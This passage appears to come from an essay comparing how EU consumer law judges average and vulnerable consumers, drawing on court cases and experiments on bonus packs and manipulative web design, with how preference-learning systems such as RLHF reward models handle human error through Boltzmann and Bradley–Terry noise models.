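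Foreseeability may be one barrier. Companies often use A/B testing, showing customers different versions of a page and keeping the one that sells most. Software can automate this and learn which version works best on each person, without anyone at the company knowing why. If a red countdown clock works mainly on anxious people, the company may say it never foresaw exploiting anxiety. A court could answer that a firm that automatically searches for whatever sells should expect to find people's weaknesses, but Article 5(3) does not settle the point.

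*EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues, 2021), a report for a project of the consumer organisation BEUC, goes further and treats digital vulnerability as a condition all consumers share. The firm designs the environment in which consumers choose, collects data about them and can adjust the design to each of them, so even a well-informed and careful person is in a weak position. On this account, vulnerability results more from the relationship between the consumer and the firm than from any trait of the consumer.

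If everyone is vulnerable online, Article 5(3) has no special group to protect, and the law has to change in some other way. The DSA Observatory (2026), which studies EU rules for online services, proposes making the exploitation of digital vulnerability a breach of professional diligence. That would shift the focus from how consumers choose to how traders should behave. It might protect consumers better, but a preference learner would learn less from it, because a finding that a firm had breached this duty would not show whose choices the firm had distorted or by how much.

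### The case for fixed categories

The usual reply to these objections is that traders need to know in advance whom they must protect. Ondrejová regards infirmity, age and credulity as a closed list because of the wording of Article 5(3) and because member states may not adopt stricter rules than the Directive. In her view, a national court that added financial distress or digital vulnerability would be changing the law. She accepts that infirmity and credulity can cover many situations, but says they cannot cover new kinds of vulnerability.

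The Commission's guidance describes the listed causes as "indicative only", and Duivenvoorde also thinks the list is open, citing recital 19. Ondrejová answers that guidance does not bind courts and cannot change the Directive. She is right about the guidance, but the recital is part of the Directive, and courts use recitals to interpret the articles.

Her account of the categories also weakens the argument from certainty. Under infirmity she includes pregnant women, the bereaved, foreigners, people who cannot use the internet, travellers stranded at an airport, many customers of banks and energy companies, and people who buy in physical shops, whom Prague's Municipal Court considers less cautious than online buyers. Under credulity she includes parents, pet owners, unemployed people and anyone whose boiler has broken down. She presumably means that unemployment counts only when it makes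 someone weak or credulous, but a trader would find that no easier to predict than an open list. Nearly everyone belongs to one of these categories at some time, which is roughly what critics of fixed groups have argued.

Certainty is a better argument for clear categories such as age. A toy company can easily find out that children watch a programme, but a newspaper cannot know which of its readers are getting divorced. *Not all consumers are the same* accepts that some consumers will always receive too little protection because EU law treats nearly all consumers alike, and it regards this as partly inevitable. *Digital Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, argues that the existing benchmarks are flexible and that new ones could leave people unsure which standard applies. The European Commission's 2024 review of consumer law, by contrast, recorded recurring criticism that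 the definition of a vulnerable consumer is too narrow and rigid.

Privacy is another argument for fixed categories. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), an article by the technology trade association CCIA, reports on a discussion that CCIA held in Brussels in September 2026. Participants warned that firms would have to collect or infer more about people, including about their health, to know who was vulnerable at a given moment. This would conflict with the principle in EU data protection law that firms should collect no more personal data than they need.

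The privacy objection is strong against a duty to look for vulnerable customers, but weak where a firm already holds the information and uses it to sell. A firm that can tell when people feel insecure does not need more data to avoid targeting them. Designers of systems that learn customers' preferences face a similar trade-off. If a system could detect that a customer was grieving or exhausted, it could give less weight to what she bought that evening, but the same information would help it sell her things she did not want.

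### How newer laws word the exception

The United Kingdom, which applied the 2005 Directive as a member state, has since rewritten the exception. Section 247 of its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 still requires that the trader could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability, but omits the words "only" and "clearly identifiable". It lists age, physical or mental health, credulity and "the circumstances they are in" among the things that can make a group vulnerable. A court could therefore treat residents who live alone as the group and protect Frank as well as Elsa, if the alarm company could have foreseen the effect on them.

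The British wording also specifies that members of the group must be particularly vulnerable to the practice causing them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The court must then decide a similar question, whether the practice would change the average member's decision. An authority that has shown a group is vulnerable in this sense has therefore probably proved most of its case.

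The Digital Fairness Act proposal makes a narrower change. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the proposed Article 5(3) replaces "mental or physical infirmity" with "disability", keeps age and credulity, and adds any specific misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The addition comes from Article 9 of the 2005 Directive, where it helps identify aggressive practices. The academics in Tech Policy Press see the change as recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from membership of a category.

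The new wording would probably cover a recent bereavement. Ondrejová's objection to adding new causes would then be much weaker, because the legislature itself would have added them. But the circumstance has to be grave, so a low phone battery or a bad Monday morning would be unlikely to qualify, and most of the online examples that Strycharz and Duivenvoorde give would remain outside the exception. Frank's loneliness is a borderline case, and he would have a stronger case under the British wording.

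Article 13 of the proposal would prohibit a trader from using customer profiles to set personalised prices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process additional personal data to find out. This meets CCIA's concern about privacy, but it gives firms a reason to avoid learning who is vulnerable. A pricing program might charge anxious customers more without labelling them as anxious, and the firm could then say it did not know. Article 5(3) of the 2005 Directive is stricter in this respect, because it depends on what a trader should have foreseen.

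According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposal's article on personalised advertising does not include this ban. It covers minors and the use of sensitive data, such as health data.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability resulting from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not list credulity. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It can protect a single person as well as a group, so a court need not construct an average member or decide who belongs to the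 group.

If the alarm company used an AI system to find isolated older people and send each one the message most likely to frighten them, Elsa might be able to rely on this ban. But unlike Article 5(3), the ban requires significant harm. If she could easily afford the alarm and came to like having it, the ban might not apply, even though the message had changed her decision.

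## How courts and experiments establish how consumers react

Whichever benchmark applies, a judge usually decides how the imagined consumer would react from her own knowledge of life. In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a case about egg labels, the Court of Justice held that a court may order a survey or an expert report in a particularly difficult case, but only "as guidance for its judgment", so even a clear survey result does not bind it.

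### Judges, polls and percentages

The Court had settled such questions itself whenever it thought it had enough information and the answer was clear, and had otherwise left them to national courts. In a 1992 case, for example, sellers had advertised imported cars as new although somebody had already registered them for import. The Court left the national court to decide whether knowing about the registration would have deterred "a significant number of consumers" from buying. The advertised low prices were misleading only if a significant number had decided to buy without knowing that the cars had fewer accessories.

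The Court later left it to national law to decide how many consumers must be misled, and under recital 18 of the 2005 Directive the test is not statistical. No particular share of misled consumers is therefore decisive under the Directive, though a judge would struggle to call a reaction typical if a good poll found it in only 5 people out of 100.

EU food law requires more evidence than the 2005 Directive, under which a court can decide what the average consumer makes of an advertisement without scientific evidence. Producers may add symbols or graphics to the words and numbers in a nutrition table only if "scientifically valid evidence" shows that the average consumer understands them. Schebesta and Purnhagen (2020), in *Island or Ocean*, connect this 2011 rule with a more modern idea of the average consumer that takes account of behavioural research.

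A poll can show whether a practice misleads consumers, but not whether it changes what they buy. Suppose an authority shows the alarm company's leaflet to 500 residents, and 300 of them think there have been dozens of burglaries. The authority still doesn't know whether the leaflet leads them to buy alarms. To find out, it could send another 500 residents a leaflet with the actual numbers and compare the two groups' orders. Such an experiment comes closest to the comparison in Article 2(e) between what consumers decide with the practice and without it.

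### What the Court's own judgments reveal

If the Court of Justice predicted consumers' reactions consistently, national judges could copy its method. To see whether it does, Schebesta and Purnhagen searched for the Court's judgments on the 2005 Directive that contain the words "average consumer" and had found 28 by May 2019. Fifteen concerned the strict interpretation of rules, such as whether the Annex I list is exhaustive, and in one the Court did not interpret the Directive. The researchers used text-analysis software to code the remaining 12 for how the Court described the consumer, how it applied the test and whom it told to decide.

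They found "no clear pattern". In some judgments the Court considers what buyers know or are technically able to do, as it did with the SIM cards. In others it mentions the average consumer but examines the information instead. In *Dyson* (2018), a vacuum-cleaner seller had not told buyers how the energy-efficiency tests were done. The Court looked at what the EU's energy label requires, concluded that the omission could not be misleading, and inferred the average consumer's reaction from that, so evidence about actual buyers would have made no difference.

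The only firm rule is that the Court presumes price to be a determining factor in the average consumer's decision. A trader who misstates a price will therefore find it hard to argue that the correct price would not have changed anyone's decision.

The Court also varies in how much help it gives national judges. When the Carrefour chain compared prices in its largest stores with those in rivals' ordinary supermarkets, the Court said the advertising was highly likely to be misleading. In the case about computers with pre-installed software, it left the answer open. Schebesta and Purnhagen would like more guidance on which kinds of practice mislead the average consumer in general, since that is a question of EU law. National courts would still decide how a typical consumer reacts in particular circumstances.

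The analysis covers only the Court of Justice, which rarely makes the final finding, and it predates *Compass Banca*. National judges may be more systematic. But these 12 judgments offer little basis for a model of buyers beyond the importance of price.

### Bonus packs and the *Mars* assumption

The Court held in *Mars* that reasonably circumspect consumers may be deemed to know that the size of a coloured band on a wrapper need not match the extra quantity inside. Purnhagen and van Herpen (2017), in *Can Bonus Packs Mislead Consumers*, compared this assumption with what people perceive. They expected anchoring, a bias in which an initial value, even an irrelevant one, pulls people's estimates towards it.

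The ice-cream bar was no longer on sale, so the researchers used a Dutch coffee pack that held 10% extra and had "+10% free" printed in a yellow area covering 28% of the pack. They also made three altered versions: one with the same words in a yellow area of the correct size, one with the words alone, and one with the large yellow area but no figure. Each of 126 students at a Dutch university examined one pack. After the researchers took it away, the students marked on an outline of the pack where the extra coffee began, estimated the percentage, and rated how generous the bonus was.

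The correct line was 20 mm from the top. Students who had seen the original pack drew it at 39 mm on average, while those who had seen the correctly sized area drew it at 22 mm. Of the 29 who saw the original, 83% drew the line too low and 52% put it at more than twice the correct depth. Yet the two groups gave almost identical numerical estimates, about 14%. Students who saw the large area without a figure guessed 22%, and Anna, the kiosk customer who expected a quarter more ice cream, resembles them.

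So the printed figure corrected the quantity people reported but not how they pictured it. Sixteen students who had seen the original pack correctly reported 10% and still drew the line at 33 mm. The pack would have seemed misleading in a survey that used drawings but not in one that used only percentages. A judge who orders a poll therefore has to consider which of these beliefs matters to a buyer.

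The students were a small and unrepresentative sample, as the researchers acknowledge, and they judged one product in one country. The researchers suspect the effect may be larger among people with less education or more distractions, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not test whether anyone would have bought the coffee because of the yellow area, an effect the Directive also requires for a misleading practice.

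A second experiment filled that gap. In *Oversized Area Indications on Bonus Packs Fail to Affect Consumers' Transactional Decisions*, Purnhagen, van Herpen and colleagues (2021) gave 309 Dutch students a gingerbread in a bonus pack and an ordinary one that was either presented with it or shown afterwards. The bonus gingerbread was 20% larger. Its pack had a coloured area marking the extra amount, which was either the correct size, oversized at nearly 30% but with the correct figure, or oversized with no figure. At the end, each student could take home one of the two gingerbreads or €1.50.

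The oversized area again distorted perception. The extra gingerbread measured 5 cm. Students who had seen the oversized area with the correct figure drew it as 8.7 cm, and those who had seen an area of the right size drew it as 7.3 cm. Seeing the ordinary gingerbread next to it did not help. But the size of the area had no statistically significant effect on what the students chose. They considered the packaging with the oversized area slightly less honest, but did not consider the company more manipulative.

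On this evidence, the wrapper deceives people but may still be lawful, because under *Trento Sviluppo* a deceptive practice is misleading only if it is also likely to change a decision. A preference learner might be right to treat such purchases as evidence of what the buyers prefer, since their false belief apparently didn't matter much to them.

The area may still affect choices in some cases. The researchers based the sample size on the effect found in the coffee experiment, which concerned perception. With only about 50 students in each of six groups, they could easily have missed a smaller effect on choice. The bonus pack also cost the students no more than the ordinary one, so anyone who wanted more gingerbread had a reason to take it whether the extra was 20% or 30%. That difference would matter more if a rival brand were slightly cheaper. The researchers recommend testing sales data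 and products that are harder to compare.

### Choices that contradict stated preferences

The two experiments with packs did not establish what the students wanted. Researchers working for the European Commission tried to establish what people wanted when making choices online (Lupiáñez-Villanueva, Boluda and colleagues, *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment*, 2022). *Testing for Manipulation*, by Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, describes their experiment with 7,430 people in Bulgaria, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden.

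Participants first stated the monthly discount, from nothing to €5 or more, they would want for letting an entertainment service share their data. Later they chose between two packages with the same features. The cheaper one passed their data to third parties, and its discount was always €2.50 smaller than the one they had asked for. Someone who had asked for €4, for example, was offered €1.50. Choosing the cheaper package therefore contradicted the participant's own figure. The researchers called that choice inconsistent and paid 50 cents for it, compared with €5 for a consistent choice.

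Some participants saw a plain page and others saw one of three manipulative designs. The first hid the information about data behind three dots that the participant had to click. The second urged people not to waste time looking for something to watch and to take the cheaper package. The third added a picture chosen to suit the participant's personality.

The researchers also simulated "average" and "vulnerable" consumers. They paid the "average" participants to explain their choice in writing, and these participants took 144 seconds on average. The "vulnerable" participants saw a 30-second clock, lost money with every second, and took 24 seconds.

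| Page | "Average" (paid to explain) | "Vulnerable" (paid to hurry) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain page, inconsistent choices | 38% | 45% |
| Hidden information | +12.3 points | +5.8 points |
| Emotional message | +6.0 points | +4.2 points (not significant) |
| Emotional message and picture | +9.8 points | +5.5 points |

The left-hand column matters more for the legal benchmark. These participants had time and could earn money by being careful, so they were probably more circumspect than most people who subscribe to a streaming service. The designs still led more of them astray. In *Compass Banca* the Court asked for proof that a practice can distort the behaviour even of a reasonably observant and circumspect person, and an experiment like this could help supply that proof.

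The right-hand column is easy to misread because hurried participants made more inconsistent choices overall, but the manipulative designs increased their error rate by less. A court asks what difference the practice makes, and by that measure the "vulnerable" group was less affected. One likely reason is that hurried participants were already inconsistent close to half the time on the plain page. That is the rate expected from someone picking between two packages at random, so the designs had less room to raise it.

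The researchers also used "vulnerable" differently from Article 5(3). They put ordinary people under time pressure rather than selecting older, ill or credulous people, so the results cannot show how an 84-year-old living alone would respond to the same page. Their approach fits the view that vulnerability depends on the situation, though hurry is so common that courts sometimes attribute it to the average consumer, as the General Court did with shoppers buying olive oil.

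Even on the plain page, 38% of careful participants chose inconsistently, going against the discount they had said they would want for their data. Some may have picked that figure without much thought. Others may have stumbled over the arithmetic, because the page gave one price for three months and the other for a year. Each inconsistent choice cost the participant €4.50, so it is reasonable to treat most of them as mistakes in the task, but the payments do not prove that the stated discount was what the participant would really want for her data. The researchers could recognise a mistake because they had asked for a figure in advance and paid people to follow it, whereas a preference learner that observes only subscriptions has neither the figure nor the payments to rely on.

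The study also tested a remedy by showing some participants a summary after they chose and requiring them to confirm or change their selection. This did not significantly reduce inconsistent choices. The result gives some reason to doubt that a chance to reconsider is enough by itself, although a prompt seconds later is much weaker than the seven-day interval in *Compass Banca*.

In *The transaction test* (2026), Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues add a second experiment that avoids the problem of unreliable stated preferences. They told each participant what data protection was worth and paid them the value of the package they chose minus its price. Hiding the information raised inconsistent choices from 36% to 79%, far above what guessing would produce. An emotional page with a coloured button raised inconsistent choices by 18 percentage points when it promoted the worse package, while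 a similar page promoting the better package lowered them by 15 points.

Many earlier studies measured only whether a design changes behaviour, and by that measure both emotional pages would look equally bad. The transaction test instead measures whether the design leads people to make worse choices, judged by their own preferences.

But they go too far in presenting the test as a translation of the legal concept of unfairness. A court does not ask whether the consumer ended up with something she liked less. Clara loved the electric bicycle that a false claim had led her to buy. Her purchase would count as a success in the transaction test, yet a court could still condemn the claim.

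The test also offsets some consumers' losses against others' gains. Bogliacino and colleagues imagine a new offer that would suit most customers but that many ignore out of habit. If the firm makes it the default, some customers end up with a worse offer, but more get a better one they would have missed. The default would therefore pass the test. That may be the right policy, but a preference learner would still infer the wrong preferences for the customers who lost out.

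### Who is susceptible

If some groups were much easier to manipulate than others, a separate benchmark for them would be justified. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, looked for such differences on a fictional trading platform offering a financial product. They tested wording that shames people for refusing, buttons that make the profitable option stand out, and pages that are easy to enter but hard to leave. To make the setting realistic, they asked users who accepted the offer to pay immediately.

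People in all groups were susceptible, with only weak evidence that income, education or age made a material difference. Having to enter payment details after accepting reduced the effect. Zac and colleagues infer that people are most exposed on sites that store their card details and let them buy with one click. This suggests that a preference learner may learn more about a purchase from the number of steps before payment than from the buyer's age.

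The result supports allowing for bias in the average consumer, not just in special groups. It fits an American survey cited by Zac and colleagues, in which the median consumer showed 10 of 17 biases, and biases varied more within the most educated group than between the most and least educated. But other researchers have found less educated people more susceptible, and weak evidence of a difference does not prove the groups are equal. Of the three characteristics compared, only age is listed in Article 5(3), so the comparison does not directly test the other listed causes, infirmity and credulity. Zac and colleagues also measured only whether people accepted the offer, not how many would have been glad of it.

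Surveys of victims suggest a similar pattern. Duivenvoorde compared four surveys about misleading lotteries, health claims and pyramid schemes, commissioned by consumer authorities in Britain, the Netherlands, the United States and Canada. People on low incomes were somewhat more often victims in the Dutch survey, but differences between groups were limited, and older people reported falling victim less often than others. These results partly reflect who encounters the practices, and people who never realise that a trader has deceived them cannot report it. The surveys therefore do not show that older people recognise a given deception more easily.

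The Commission had also funded an earlier attempt to measure vulnerability, *Consumer vulnerability across key markets in the European Union* (2016). According to Purnhagen and colleagues, behavioural scientists tested in that study whether their methods could determine who is vulnerable, and the Commission used the findings in its guidance on the Directive. Such guidance can bring behavioural evidence before a court, though judges are free to ignore it.

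Evidence on manipulative design is growing but remains uneven. In *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns*, Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty (2026) still describe knowledge of real-world effects as "diffuse". A judge who wants evidence on a particular interface may well have to commission it.

### Whether the standard has to match behaviour

A defender of *Mars* could accept all these results and reply that the average consumer is a legal standard. People who misjudge a wrapper should look more carefully, and the standard would be no more wrong for their mistakes than a speed limit is because most drivers exceed it. Purnhagen and van Herpen accept much of this argument and also call the benchmark normative. They want courts to weigh experiments alongside other considerations, such as free trade, without treating the data as decisive.

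The finding that 83% of students made the mistake does not prove a judgment wrong, because no experiment can settle how much care the law may require of consumers.

But once a court has chosen a level of care, how people who take that much care react is a question of fact. The 16 students who remembered the printed 10% had noticed the relevant information, which is a fair sign that they were observant, yet the yellow area still misled them about the size of the bonus. Sixteen people are too few to base a judgment on. A larger experiment of the same kind, which first identified careful participants and then measured their mistakes, would test the Court's assumption on people who meet the legal standard.

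The reply is even weaker when applied to the consumer's decision. A legislature can declare that shoppers ought to read percentages, but whether a wrapper changes what they buy is a question of fact. Since the Directive requires a likely effect on decisions, evidence about decisions is relevant however demanding the benchmark is. This evidence will not always favour consumers. A trader accused of using an oversized band could cite the gingerbread experiment in its defence, and the authority would then need better evidence than the judge's impression of the wrapper.

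## How preference learners model human error

A court that is unsure how consumers react can order a survey, but a preference learner usually has only a record of choices. Its designers therefore have to assume how those choices depart from what people want. This assumption is called a noise model, and most designers start from the same formula for it.

### The Boltzmann model

Suppose a canteen offers soup and salad every day, and a system has to learn from Greta's lunches which she prefers. If it assumed that she always takes the dish she values more, it could not explain one salad among fifty soups. The Boltzmann model allows for slips by making the better option more likely instead of certain:

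P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and U(a) is the option's utility, a number representing how much she values it. The function exp raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power in brackets, which always gives a positive number. The sum Σ covers every available option b, including a, so the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she chooses the better option.

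If soup is worth 3 to Greta, salad is worth 2 and β is 1, then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) about 7.4. The probability that she picks soup is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. With a β of 3 it rises to 95%, and with a β of 0 she picks at random. If salad is worth 2.9 instead and β is 1, she picks soup only 52% of the time. Mistakes are therefore common when the options are close in value and rare when they are far apart, which is much of the model's appeal.

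A preference learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer values from choices. If Greta takes soup on 73 days out of 100 and β is 1, soup must be worth 1 more to her than salad. If β is 0.5, it must be worth 2 more, because her choices determine only β multiplied by the gap in value. Designers often set β to 1. This does little harm as long as the same β applies to every choice, since a wrong value scales all the gaps by the same factor.

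For tasks with several steps, such as driving, U(a) becomes the total reward a person can expect after taking action a. Inferring rewards from actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the Boltzmann model among the field's three most common models of behaviour, alongside perfect optimality and maximal causal entropy, which is closely related to the Boltzmann model.

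### Learning from comparisons

When there are only two options, the formula simplifies to

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(a) − U(b))))

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. It began as a way to rank competitors in sports, according to *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats "Bradley–Terry" and "Boltzmann-rational" as two names for the same assumption.

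Chatbot developers use this formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on people's choices between two answers. A neural network called a reward model learns to score each answer. If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the formula gives that choice a probability of 73%. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the training penalty is larger. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents this as the standard framework, and adds that real data often violate its assumptions.

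### What the formula assumes

In the Boltzmann model, the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap in utility between the options. If the gaps are equal, the model predicts as many mistakes in choosing between two ice creams as between two phone tariffs, even though comparing tariffs takes arithmetic. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann person would need a perfect estimate of what each option is worth. The model allows for slips in choosing but not for misjudging an option's value, so it leaves out bounded rationality.

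The model also assumes that mistakes favour no particular direction. As long as β is positive, people choose the better of two options more than half the time, so the model cannot represent a mistake that most people make. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives a famous example. People read that Linda is bright, studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most then think it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A Bradley–Terry learner trained on these judgements would give the wrong answer the higher score, and more data of the same kind would increase its confidence in that ranking.

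The model also does not account for how options are presented. Utility depends only on the dish, so a diner is as likely to choose soup when it is at the top of the menu as when it is at the bottom. Finally, one β and one set of utilities are usually used for everybody, so careful and bored annotators are treated as equally reliable, and people who want different things are treated as if they wanted the same things.

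Even a single person's choices may not fit any set of scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different feature matters in each comparison. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that in such cases the standard method finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed preferences, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The scores can then depend on which answers the developers happened to pair, as well as on what people like.

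### Why behaviour cannot test the assumptions

Data can show that the Bradley–Terry formula fits badly, but a good fit is much weaker evidence that the formula is right. Suppose annotators overrate long answers by one point. Their choices may still follow the formula perfectly, with scores equal to quality plus the bonus for length. The reward model will then predict new comparisons well but be wrong about what the annotators would want on reflection. As with the contracts signed in front of a courier, more comparisons of this kind would not reveal the error.

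Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. They then assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so that lack of data cannot be the problem. Many combinations of planner and reward function still produce the same behaviour. If Greta always takes soup, at least three explanations fit:

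| How Greta chooses | What the dishes are worth to her | What she eats |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally: she takes what she values most | Soup 1, salad 0 | Soup |
| Anti-rationally: she takes what she values least | Soup −1, salad 0 | Soup |
| Indifferently: she takes soup whatever it is worth | Soup 0, salad 0 | Soup |

Watching Greta order in other restaurants does not show whether she is rational. Whatever she orders, an observer can assign the dish a value of 1 and call her rational, or a value of −1 and call her anti-rational. The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of both β and U leaves their product, and therefore every probability, unchanged. Designers avoid the problem by requiring β to be positive, but they cannot confirm that assumption by observing what she orders.

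A preference for simpler hypotheses does not let a learner rule out anti-rational Greta, however absurd that hypothesis seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation of Greta's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. The three explanations in the table need almost nothing more, so they are among the simplest available. Adding two minus signs to a program for a sensible account of her values and biases turns it into a program for the reverse account.

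They also argue that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and the proofs assume a reasonably ordinary programming language. But even if the conjecture is false, we cannot use simplicity to distinguish Greta's values from their opposites.

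People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so the result does not mean that preferences are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable motive or a mistake, and that a machine would need some of these too, however much data it had.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts this limit and proposes working around it by collecting behaviour on tasks where researchers already know the rewards. If drivers in a simulator want to avoid obstacles, their collisions show how skilled they are, and a system can learn from many such examples how behaviour relates to goals. The method assumes that the researchers are right about the goals in the training tasks and that people err in similar ways elsewhere. These two assumptions are easier to defend than the one they replace,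 but the second would be doubtful if a system learned about mistakes from a driving game and then applied what it learned to mortgages.

### Modelling particular biases

Another approach is to write a known bias into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. It multiplies a reward's value by 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 and d counts days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110, then changes her mind on day 30 and takes the $100.

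One preference-learning model that includes hyperbolic discounting has been applied to a person walking through a small grid of streets in search of lunch. One walker sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. Another takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A model that allows only for random slips explains neither route well. Hyperbolic discounting can explain both, because the first walker does not foresee the temptation and the second does.

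In a further test, the walker went to the donut shop twice and the cafe once. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts. The model with the bias gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. This is weak support, because the 7-point margin of error on the human figure includes an even split. The 59% also depends on a prior assumption about random noise, and rises if large random errors are assumed to be less likely. The three lunches alone therefore did not settle the walker's preference, as the impossibility result would suggest.

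The model also has to treat the walker's long-term judgement as the real preference and the craving as the error. Most people would agree when the craving is for cigarettes, but donuts are more debatable. Treating the judgement as the real preference is a normative assumption, and an advantage of this approach is that the designer has to state it openly. The drawback is that somebody has to identify each bias in advance and describe it mathematically.

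### Letting β vary

A less ambitious change keeps the Boltzmann formula but lets β vary. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) makes β depend on both the person and the question, so a nurse might have a high β for medical answers and a low one for legal answers. The learning system is not given these values and has to learn who is reliable on which topics. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) instead fits a separate β to each type of feedback, such as comparing two options or demonstrating a task. No type was always the most informative, and using the right β mattered especially when the system chose what to ask next.

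*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) found that the most rational teacher, the one with the highest β, is not always the most informative one to ask. If someone who prefers soup never chooses salad by mistake, her choices reveal only that she prefers soup. If she chooses salad by mistake on 27 days out of 100, they also reveal how strongly she prefers soup.

More recent work, such as *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, estimates each rater's quality together with the items' scores. But without known right answers, such a method has to judge raters largely by how well their choices fit everyone else's. If 80 raters like short answers and 20 like long ones, the method may treat the 20 as unreliable when they only have different tastes, and if all 100 share a bias, it will treat them all as reliable.

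Horter and colleagues address shared biases by adjusting β for each comparison. They ask a language model how likely the chosen answer is to reflect a cognitive bias. β stays close to 1 if the estimate is low, but falls towards 0 if it is high, so that the comparison has almost no effect on the reward model. Because the estimate concerns the chosen answer and not just the question, a correct answer to the Linda problem still counts fully.

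They tested the method on a large set of questions designed to trigger biases. They simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, and trained a small language model on these choices. Before training, the model gave the correct answer 42% of the time. After training with a fixed β, it did so less than 2% of the time, whether β was 0.1 or 1. With the adjusted β, it did so 68% of the time. A fixed β fails at any value because it discounts good and bad choices equally.

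Much of this striking improvement comes from the language model that detects the bias. If that detector were perfect, the reward model would learn the detector's output, whichever answer most people had chosen. Consistent with this, results improved by more than 80 points for the 21 biases that the detector recognised best, but by at most one point for the four it could hardly recognise. The questions also had correct answers, unlike a choice between soup and salad. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but reply that they allow this only where long-established psychological research has found people to be less rational.

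### Hidden differences between people

A learner can go wrong by pooling data from people who want different things, even if none of them makes mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the learner's data, such as the chooser's identity, purpose or state of mind. On this view, some irrationality is also hidden context.

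Their main example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. It could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80 of 100 users are well off, find the information slightly annoying, and lose 1 unit of utility each, while the other 20 need it and gain 10 each. Mentioning the grant raises total utility by 120. But 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so a Bradley–Terry learner scores that answer about 1.4 points higher, and the chatbot stops mentioning the grant.

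If every pair of options is equally likely to be compared, the standard preference-learning method ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another option. It reflects how many people prefer an option, but not how strongly. The ranking still matches average utility if hidden influences on people's choices affect all options in the same random way. In general, though, no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are.

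Their own method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tried it on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the reward model's training data did not record which aim each annotator had used. The range was wide where the two aims conflicted. When they scored each answer by the bottom of its range, one version of the reward model scored the harmful answer to a manipulative prompt higher in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for a standard model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

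Developers can see from a wide range that people disagree, but not why. The Pell Grant users differ because they have different needs, whereas two people who disagree about Linda differ because one of them is wrong. Other kinds of data can help developers identify differences in need. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying the types of annotator in a mixed group requires rankings of at least three answers, rather than pairwise choices. But even a complete ranking from each person would not show which rankings contain mistakes.

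### What happens when the error model is wrong

Every noise model is a simplification, so it matters how much a wrong one distorts what the learner infers. Skalse and Abate studied this for a learner with unlimited data. They found that a learner using the Boltzmann model still ranks every possible course of action correctly when its β is wrong, but that any other error in the model can make some of the ranking wrong.

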